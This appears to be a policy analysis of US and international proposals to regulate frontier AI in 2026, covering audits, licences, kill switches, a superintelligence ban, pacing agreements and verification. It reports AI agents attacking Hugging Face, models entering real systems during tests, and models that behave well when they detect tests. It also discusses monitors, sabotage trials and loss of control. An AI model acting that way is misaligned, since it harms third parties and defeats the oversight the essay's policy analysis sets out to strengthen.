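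These powers will help with alignment only if the Commission has staff who can recognise a misaligned model, perhaps one that behaves well when it detects a test. The Commission's orders also concern the European market, so it could keep a model from European customers, but the developer could still train it in California and use it for research.

New York and Illinois come closest among the states to requiring permission to operate a frontier model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The engrossed Illinois bill has the same rule from 1 January 2027, with yearly renewal. In both states the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts,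 and need not include anything about whether the model is safe. Large developers share the cost of administering the law in both states. New York's new office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

#### Two proposals in Congress

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in the House in July 2026. According to WLRN, it would require audits and assessments that vary with a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license independent organisations to carry out assessments, including of how companies respond to the risks they find. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could seek civil or criminal penalties if the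 company refused.

This would address a weakness of the Illinois law, under which a bad audit can lead to a fine but not a halt. It would also cover development, which a market recall does not. But "imminent" is a demanding test. Some alignment problems build up slowly, as when a company gives more and more of its research to models whose work nobody can check, and that risk might never look imminent.

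The other proposal comes from three senators: Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz. They are revising a 2023 bill by Klobuchar and Thune that would have required developers of the riskiest systems to certify that they met federal testing standards. Drafts of the new version would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms, according to a Politico report cited by WLRN.

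Legal liability gives a company a reason to look for faults that auditors' checklists omit. It works less well for the worst catastrophes, because a company cannot pay damages that far exceed its assets. Self-certification creates a conflict of interest, because a developer that wants its model to pass also judges the evidence that outsiders most want to check.

If the Frontier Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. AP reported that the ideas under discussion in December included continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting, so a later bill could keep much of the act's approach.

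### Whether federal law should override the states

Any federal law will also have to settle what happens to the state laws. The White House tried to limit them before Congress had agreed on a replacement. According to IAPP, an executive order aimed to do this through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling.

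Differences between state rules are a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though they are the usual argument for a single federal law and a concern that Levi and colleagues also raise. In the example of the deceptive model, the developer had to tell three states about the same incident, under two different deadlines. But the states use nearly identical definitions, so a developer that reports everything within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit would meet most of the requirements in all three.

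A better argument is that the effects of losing control of an AI system would extend beyond any one state. A state emergency office has no intelligence service and cannot negotiate with other countries, while a federal agency could compare incidents at every developer. This is a reason to pass a federal law, but not to remove the state laws before one exists, which would leave American developers subject only to voluntary promises.

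California and New York can let a company meet state incident-reporting duties by following federal rules that are at least as strict, though New York still requires a copy of each report. The engrossed version of the Illinois law accepts a federal substitute only if it includes equally strong audits. Congress could follow this model by setting national minimum standards and overriding only the state rules that duplicate them.

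The Trump administration has so far had other priorities for AI legislation. According to AP's summary, the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called for protecting children, containing electricity prices, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI. The summary mentions neither audits nor loss of control.

A deal is still possible because developers would like a single set of rules and many Democrats want binding ones. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, told AP that the states' laws were putting pressure on Congress to act, and that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. How well a deal would protect the public depends largely on whether it keeps the Illinois audit. A federal law that required only frameworks and incident reports, and overrode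 everything else, would leave regulators relying on each company's own account of its safety work.

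## Licences, shutdown powers and bans

A company can carry on even if an auditor finds its safety work inadequate. Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government more control over whether it can continue. Under a licence, a company needs permission before it builds or releases a system. A shutdown duty lets the company go ahead as long as it can switch the system off, and a ban forbids the system.

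The difference between licences, shutdown powers and bans matters most when nobody can tell whether a system is safe. A company that needs a licence has to wait until it can make a case that its system is safe, while a company with only a shutdown duty can continue until something goes wrong. Under a ban, a company can't proceed even with better evidence of safety unless Congress changes the law.

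Congress had passed none of these proposals by December 2026, and any that are still pending in January will lapse.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main rule | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | A ban, and a pause followed by licences for less capable systems | In committee in both chambers, November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
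| AGI Safety Act | Krishnamoorthi | AGI must be aligned with human values and obey the law | In preparation, June 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal evaluation as a condition of deployment | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |

### What the bills would do

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. It would outlaw developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also pause work on advanced systems below that level. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence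 was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

That threshold is a tenth of California's, and a cluster of 100,000 chips could reach it in about three days. By outside estimates, GPT-4 passed it in 2023, so the pause would stop work on nearly every leading model.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Each system would also need federal approval before deployment, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Besides imposing a ban, the bill would let the department order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as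 forced dissolution.

The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the head of the department. A president could end it early by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

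The U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would cover systems trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Nobody could deploy a covered system commercially without meeting the bill's duties for developers, such as giving officials detailed information about the system's training and design. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, so a company with $20 billion in revenue that broke the rule for a year would owe at least $365 million, or about 1.8 per cent of its revenue.

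This comes close to a licence, but a developer that takes part and hands over what officials ask for has complied even if the evaluation goes badly. Because the rule applies to deployment, a company could probably still train a dangerous system and use it internally.

Raja Krishnamoorthi described his plan for an AGI Safety Act at the June 2025 hearing on China. According to Transformer, he said nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". The bill would apparently set a vague standard, requiring AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Human values conflict, as Großmann argues, so a regulator would need a more precise test. Lawmakers would also have to decide who is liable when an AI system breaks a law written for people.

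#### The limits of an off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, which could include cutting off users, according to WLRN. A shutdown requirement is much easier to write into law than an alignment requirement, because an inspector can watch a company switch a system off.

But the company has to know when to use the switch, and OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The switch also has to reach every copy of the model. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but not a copy that someone has stolen or that it has published for download. Even a company that sees a warning may hesitate, since the warning could be false and shutting down a popular product is expensive. A department that can give the order itself, as in the Sanders-Casar bill, would help with the hesitation,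 but not with late detection or copies outside the developer's control.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced a bill on 9 September that might help officials and companies notice trouble sooner. Their Stop Rogue AI Act would call for NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop ways to find and control AI agents. The agency's guidelines would cover how to track agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do.

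### How the bills define superintelligence

A loose definition of AGI does little harm in a bill such as the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), which would have the Pentagon set up an AGI steering committee. But a bill with prison penalties needs a definition that lets developers tell in advance whether they would be breaking the law.

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered more systems than the description they gave when they introduced the bill, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence, but uses the term to help Congress judge how close AI systems are to it, without banning anything.

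| Wording | Test of general ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so | Or able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |
| Sanders-Casar, 23 September | Exceeds people across most domains | Or able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Works autonomously for long periods and matches or exceeds people in most domains, or could easily be modified to do so | And could change itself in ways that escape human control |

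Under the early Sanders-Casar wording, a system that matched but did not surpass people in 40 of 100 domains might have counted as superintelligence. Under the later wording, it would not. The change is probably an improvement, because a ban on systems that broadly match people would also cover AGI, which some developers may think they are already close to building.

Neither version makes clear which people the system has to beat. In Bowman's 2022 experiment, the model beat ordinary people at exam questions but fell well short of experts. If "human" means an average adult, an AI system could count as superintelligent long before it could do an expert's job. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI avoids this ambiguity by specifying the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

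The test of danger is based on what a system is able to do, so a system able to overthrow the government would be illegal even if it were perfectly aligned and never tried. Officials would have trouble proving this ability, since they can't let a system attempt an overthrow. They would have to infer it from tests of hacking, persuasion and planning.

### Three hard cases

#### Superhuman in mathematics, poor at long projects

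This system would escape the ban if mathematics counts as a single domain. But Stan's account of the bill refers to "domains or tasks", and counting tasks can give a different result. Suppose a regulator tests a system on 100 tasks, of which 80 take a person an hour each and 20 take 40 hours each. If the system beats people at all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it beats them at 80 per cent of the tasks, but those tasks account for only 80 of the 880 hours a person would need for all 100, or 9 per cent.

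The Hawley-Blumenthal definition would exclude this system, because the definition requires long autonomous work. Excluding it seems right if the fear is that one system will plan a takeover, but less safe if a company can divide AI research into thousands of short problems and have the system solve them all.

#### Weaker agents acting together

All the definitions depend on what counts as one system. Suppose a thousand agents, each worse than people at most work, can together run a company or attack a power grid. A regulator that tests them one at a time would find nothing illegal. The test of danger in the 3 September summary refers to "AI systems that have sufficient capabilities". That plural fits a group better than the singular in the later description.

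A training-compute threshold does not solve the problem, because a thousand copies of a model take no more training than one. The law could treat agents that share messages, tools or goals as a single system. This would cover a team of agents that a company planned and a group that forms without permission, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face. It would work less well for agents from several developers that meet on the open internet, because no single company would hold the licence or be able to shut them all down.

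#### Below the threshold, then improved

Suppose a developer uses $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train a model, and a year later uses another $3 \times 10^{24}$ for reinforcement learning. The total is $1.1 \times 10^{25}$, just above the Sanders-Casar threshold. The pause would cover the model only if the law counted both stages, as California's law explicitly does.

A developer can also improve a model while barely adding to the count of operations, by giving it better tools, letting it reason for longer or training it on the output of a much larger model. The ban itself has no compute threshold, so a small model that became superintelligent would still be illegal, but nobody would have been required to check it. The phrase "can easily be modified" would help, since it lets officials act on what a model could become, but they would have to decide what counts as easy. A change that takes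 one engineer a month is easy for OpenAI but may be impossible for someone who downloads a model at home.

A company usually learns what a model can do only after training it, so a ban based on ability may apply to a system that already exists. The sponsors seem to recognise this, since they would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. They also target the process that might lead to one. Casar said the bill would immediately halt the use of AI "to develop new AI instead of humans", and in their summary the sponsors treat a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Officials would still have to distinguish helping researchers from replacing them. Developers already use AI to write code, and the share of a project that people direct can shrink with no obvious point at which they stop being in charge.

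### The argument for a ban

The case for a ban has four premises: superintelligence may arrive soon, no known method would keep it under control, the harm could be irreversible, and governments could enforce a ban. People who accept all four may still disagree about whether the ban should be permanent.

#### It may arrive soon

Google DeepMind's researchers find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030, and Anthropic and OpenAI both want AI to do more of their research. Sceptics can reply that people have often been wrong about the pace of AI, and that those making the boldest predictions may have a commercial motive.

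A supporter of the ban doesn't need the prediction to be right, because forbidding superintelligence now imposes very little burden if it is decades away. This argument doesn't work for the pause, which applies to systems at a level that developers reached years ago. The pause would impose burdens from the first day, whether superintelligence was near or not.

#### Nobody knows how to control it

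The evidence for this premise is strong. The UK AI Security Institute knows of no technical safeguard that is reliable past AGI, and none of the four claims in its debate safety case has enough support. Developers have also struggled to contain much weaker systems. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI's agents reached four public services besides Hugging Face, that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests, and that a Meta model hacked a company after a configuration error.

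Misconfigured tests can be fixed, though, and a critic of the ban could argue that researchers will learn to align stronger models only by working with them. The method that Anthropic's agents found on small models made no measurable difference to a larger one. A long pause could therefore produce ten more years of results about systems that nobody intends to build.

Supporters can answer that much alignment research has used small models, and that researchers still have plenty to do with existing large ones. The UK institute's problems in complexity theory don't require a frontier model. But the critics have a point about the pause, which would be easier to defend if it let researchers train stronger models in isolation for safety work.

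Sanders's argument relies on companies' past promises to stop if development got ahead of their safeguards. On 3 September, according to MeriTalk, his office claimed that no company had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training in August, although it had decided for itself when to resume.

#### The harm could be irreversible

Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, endorsed the bill because he thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who also supports the bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong".

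The possibility of it going extremely right is the most serious objection to a ban. If superintelligence could cure diseases, people who die during a delay are lost for good too. Suppose it would save 10 million lives a year in a world of 8 billion people. Counting only lives, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than

$$\frac{10\ \text{million}}{8\ \text{billion}} = 0.125\ \text{percentage points}.$$

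Ten years would have to lower it by 1.25 points. For anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent seriously, the wait seems worthwhile if researchers would use the time well.

This reasoning supports a delay better than it supports a permanent ban, whose drawbacks keep growing after the risk has stopped falling. Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe either that nobody will ever make superintelligence safe enough or that people would be better off without it even if someone did. A bill that Sanders drafted in March 2026 to halt construction of AI data centres quotes a more moderate demand from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others. They called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, along with strong public support (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

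#### Governments could enforce it

Training the largest models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, but a smaller cluster could reach the bill's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. A thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 289 days. Many organisations could run a cluster of that size. As training methods improve, a dangerous system may need fewer operations, so the department would have to keep lowering the threshold and inspecting more people.

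Opponents worry most about China. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, Landes reports the criticism that an American pause without a matching international agreement could set the United States back without reducing the risk. Sanders told the Associated Press in reply that Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear treaties with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill would make it American policy to seek agreements and use export controls. The strength of this reply depends on how likely such an agreement is. An American ban alone would probably slow the race, because many of the leading developers are American, but it would give a foreign developer time to catch up.

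Landes also thinks the definition of superintelligence may be too vague to hold up in court. American judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and "exceeds human cognitive performance" leaves much open to interpretation. The recklessness requirement gives some protection to a developer that honestly misjudges a model. The department could give developers more protection by publishing the tests it will use, such as a fixed set of tasks and a score.

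Enforcement would also give power to whoever controls the department, which could decide which companies may build advanced AI, order the rest to shut down and support the seizure of their assets. Existing companies might get charters more easily than newcomers, and a government could be tempted to build what it forbids everyone else to build. Supporters can fairly reply that without a ban, a few companies would hold the power instead, with fewer legal limits on how they use it. But Casar's warning about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" applies to officials as much as executives. A department with these powers would need outside inspectors and courts able to overrule it, and a panel of scientific advisers is a weak substitute for either.

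### What could count as proof of alignment

Officials who license AI have to decide what evidence is enough. An earlier Senate bill, published by GovInfo, cited the danger of bad actors misusing AI, which could help them develop biological or chemical weapons. Capability tests can largely address that concern, but a licence meant to prevent loss of control also needs evidence of alignment.

A safety case would be the most sensible form for an application, because it makes the company state which facts its conclusion depends on. An applicant could try to establish any of three things.

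| Claim | Best available evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tries | Capability tests, including tests without written reasoning | A more capable system, or better tools added later |
| People would stop harmful behaviour in time | Trials in which testers try to get sabotage past the monitors | Unreadable reasoning, or a monitor that shares the system's blind spots |
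| Training gave the system the intended goals | Alignment audits, debate, and detection of deliberately planted faults | A system that behaves well because it recognises the tests |

Testing alone can't support a claim that a system's failure rate is very low. If a system passes $n$ independent and realistic tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Even if Astra had behaved perfectly in all 54,218 of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, that would have shown only that it failed less than about once in 18,000 similar tasks. To show a rate below one in a million, a company would need about three million tests without a failure. The calculation doesn't hold if the system can tell a test from real use.

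The methods can still support a narrow licence. Officials could reasonably approve a research agent to work in an isolated data centre for 12 hours at a time if testers had repeatedly tried to defeat its monitors and auditors had found faults that its developer planted. The licence should name the setting and expire when the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. Officials should also choose some of the tests and keep them secret, because a company that picks its own tests can train its model to pass them.

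No company could currently make this case for a superintelligent system in open use. The system would be too capable to support the first claim in the table, and people might not understand its work well enough to support the second. The third claim would rest on methods that researchers have tested only on much weaker systems. An honest licensing office would therefore refuse every application to build superintelligence today, which would have the same effect as a ban. The office could change its decision when the evidence improved, without waiting for Congress, but that freedom would also make it easier for an impatient company or president to pressure.

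## Proposals to slow development by agreement

An American law can't bind a developer in China, but an international agreement could. During 2026, several leaders of AI companies proposed that developers, and eventually governments, agree to slow development, an approach they called pacing. Under a pacing agreement, companies would keep training stronger models, but only as fast as researchers could show that their safety methods still worked. A pause would instead stop some or all training until a set date or until developers met a condition, and a ban would make training illegal.

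In a typical pause, as described in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. The developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. Pacing, by contrast, would start before any model failed. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants companies to spend enough time aligning and testing a model before they release it or use it to train its successor.

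Slowing development would give researchers time to test oversight methods before models become much more capable. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software task an AI system can complete doubles about every four months. If researchers need eight months to test an oversight method, models will be completing tasks four times as long by the time they finish. If developers slowed to one doubling every eight months, the tasks would be only twice as long.

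### The letter and the two essays

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did the same and could prove it.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of several developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported a higher total the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier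 US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. So many people probably signed partly because the request was modest. OpenAI also backed it, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards that they must meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards.

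Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, then coordinate on the pace of development, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

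*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. That is a reasonable point about harm to customers, but it doesn't address harm to others, such as Hugging Face, which was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it.

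No joint limit on training appears to have followed by December. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay were decisions that each company made alone.

### Whether AI research will feed on itself

The main fear behind these proposals is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human help. AI already does part of this work, but the overall speed-up depends heavily on how much of the work AI doesn't accelerate. If programming makes up half the work on a new model and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before.

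Growth feeds on itself only if AI speeds up research by more than each new generation of models adds to the difficulty. In a simple version,

$$T_{n+1} = T_n \times \frac{h}{s}$$

where $T_n$ is the time it takes to develop generation $n$, $s$ is how many times faster the latest model makes research, and $h$ is how many times more work the next generation needs. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months and each model makes research 25 per cent faster. If the work gets no harder, the next two generations take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and the intervals keep shrinking. If each generation also needs 25 per cent more work, every one takes 12 months, even though AI is contributing more and more.

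Nobody has publicly shown that the first case is happening. Felstead notes that Anthropic said AI had not reached full self-improvement, and that apparently exponential trends might flatten. Pachocki strongly expects progress to continue into self-improvement, but he bases this on internal results that outsiders can't check. METR's doubling time can't show whether it is happening, because companies are also buying many more chips. The experiments on automated alignment research are mixed evidence, because the agents' large gains on small models did not show up in a production model.

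This is a good reason to doubt confident dates, but a weaker one to put off preparing. thezvi argues that companies and governments have to prepare to cooperate before they need to, or they may be unable to coordinate at all.

### Whether oversight would fall behind

Faster AI research would be less worrying if it improved oversight as quickly. Pachocki points out that past progress on alignment has depended on general progress in AI. Reasoning models, for example, made it possible to monitor a written chain of thought. He also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems. A slowdown by the most careful developers could delay those defences.

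But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, and he expects confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress. Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. An AI agent can write a new test in minutes, but running a laboratory trial of biological risk or observing another agent through a long project still takes months. These problems favour pacing over a complete halt, because pacing would still give researchers stronger models to study and more time to study each one.

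### Whether anyone would slow down alone

Pachocki doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for researchers collectively. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

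The companies' own statements suggest a somewhat easier problem. Anthropic says it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did, which would make no sense in a true prisoner's dilemma. A company with this attitude might value the outcomes like this:

| | Every rival slows | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 1 |

If $p$ is the chance that every rival slows, the company should slow when $4p > 3p + (1-p)$, or when $p$ is above one half. With five rivals, each independently 85 per cent likely to slow, the chance that all of them do is 44 per cent, so the company races. If each is 90 per cent likely to slow, the chance rises to 59 per cent and the company slows. A small gain in trust could therefore change the result. But if companies secretly prefer to race while others slow, an agreement needs penalties as well as trust.

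### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agreed to slow development might violate the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing and joint cuts in output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause as a cut in output.

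The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses by its own decision faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Companies could also each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would decide when they must pause. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement among the companies, which carries the greatest risk, but it still works much like a joint agreement. The features that make an agreement dependable, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

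Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Companies that lost could have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic.

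Several experts say that companies don't need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law already allows legitimate cooperation of this kind. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety. But the main precedent, a 2014 policy statement, lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, and Mondaq warns that it may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

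John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, thinks the companies made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures and treated slower releases as a side effect. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. That would remove most of the legal risk, but it would leave the problem to Congress again.

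### From Bletchley to Shenzhen

Governments can make agreements with each other without worrying about antitrust law. At the series of AI summits they have held since 2023, they have discussed risk at length but said very little about the pace of AI development.

| Summit | Main result | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on the risks of advanced AI, signed by the United States and China | None |
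| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety commitments from 16 AI companies | Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and UK declined to sign | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A voluntary declaration, mostly about access to AI and its benefits | None |

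The Seoul promise came closest to a slowdown agreement. Around the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' commitments but said governments needed to enforce transparency about the companies' safety plans. Governments left the promise itself voluntary, and leading companies later weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

The United States and China began a separate dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two countries agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Only the American announcement uses Trump's term "super intelligence".

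Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Reports of the meeting don't mention the exchange of testing methods.

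None of this slows the training of AI models. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect competition over AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The incident channel could be useful, but it needs institutions that may not yet exist in either country. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would also have been little help during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI recognised its own agents too late. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September agreement might be close to the most that relations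 between the two countries would allow. The promise of guardrails in November suggests that slightly more may be possible, if it leads to anything.

### What a rival could check

Any agreement between companies or countries needs a way to detect cheating. A developer's largest facilities are hard to hide, but much of the work that improves a model happens inside them, where it is harder to observe.

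| Activity | What a rival could see from outside | What inspectors could check inside |
|---|---|---|
| Building a data centre | Construction, power lines and cooling equipment | The number and type of chips |
| One very large training run | Perhaps heavy, steady use of power | Whether thousands of chips are working on one job |
| Reinforcement learning | Very little | Training records, if they are complete |
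| Inventing a better training method | Almost nothing | Only what staff or documents reveal |

Reinforcement learning is especially hard to detect because the model spends much of the time writing answers, just as it does for customers. An observer measuring power or network traffic may not be able to tell this training from ordinary use.

Inspectors would also have to account for nearly all of a company's chips. Suppose a company has a million chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, and secretly trains a model on 5 per cent of them. It could complete a run of $10^{26}$ calculations, California's threshold for a frontier model, in about 58 days. Embedded evaluators might notice, but they don't see everything. The American and Chinese governments would probably be much more reluctant to admit each other's inspectors.

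Pacing is harder to verify than a complete halt to large training runs, because during a halt any such run is a violation. Under a pacing agreement some runs are legal, so inspectors have to judge whether each one is too large or too soon. The parties also need to agree on what to limit. A cap on computing power is the easiest to measure, but if better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, effective computing power can still double every year under a fixed cap. A cap on capability would more directly limit what people fear, but, as with a ban, a developer might not learn that it had broken the rule until after training the model.

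Felstead adds that the parties to a pause must agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Governments could test the technical checks before settling these questions, for example by letting inspectors examine a single declared data centre. Finding out in a trial that the checks don't work would do much less harm than finding out after a country has slowed its own development.
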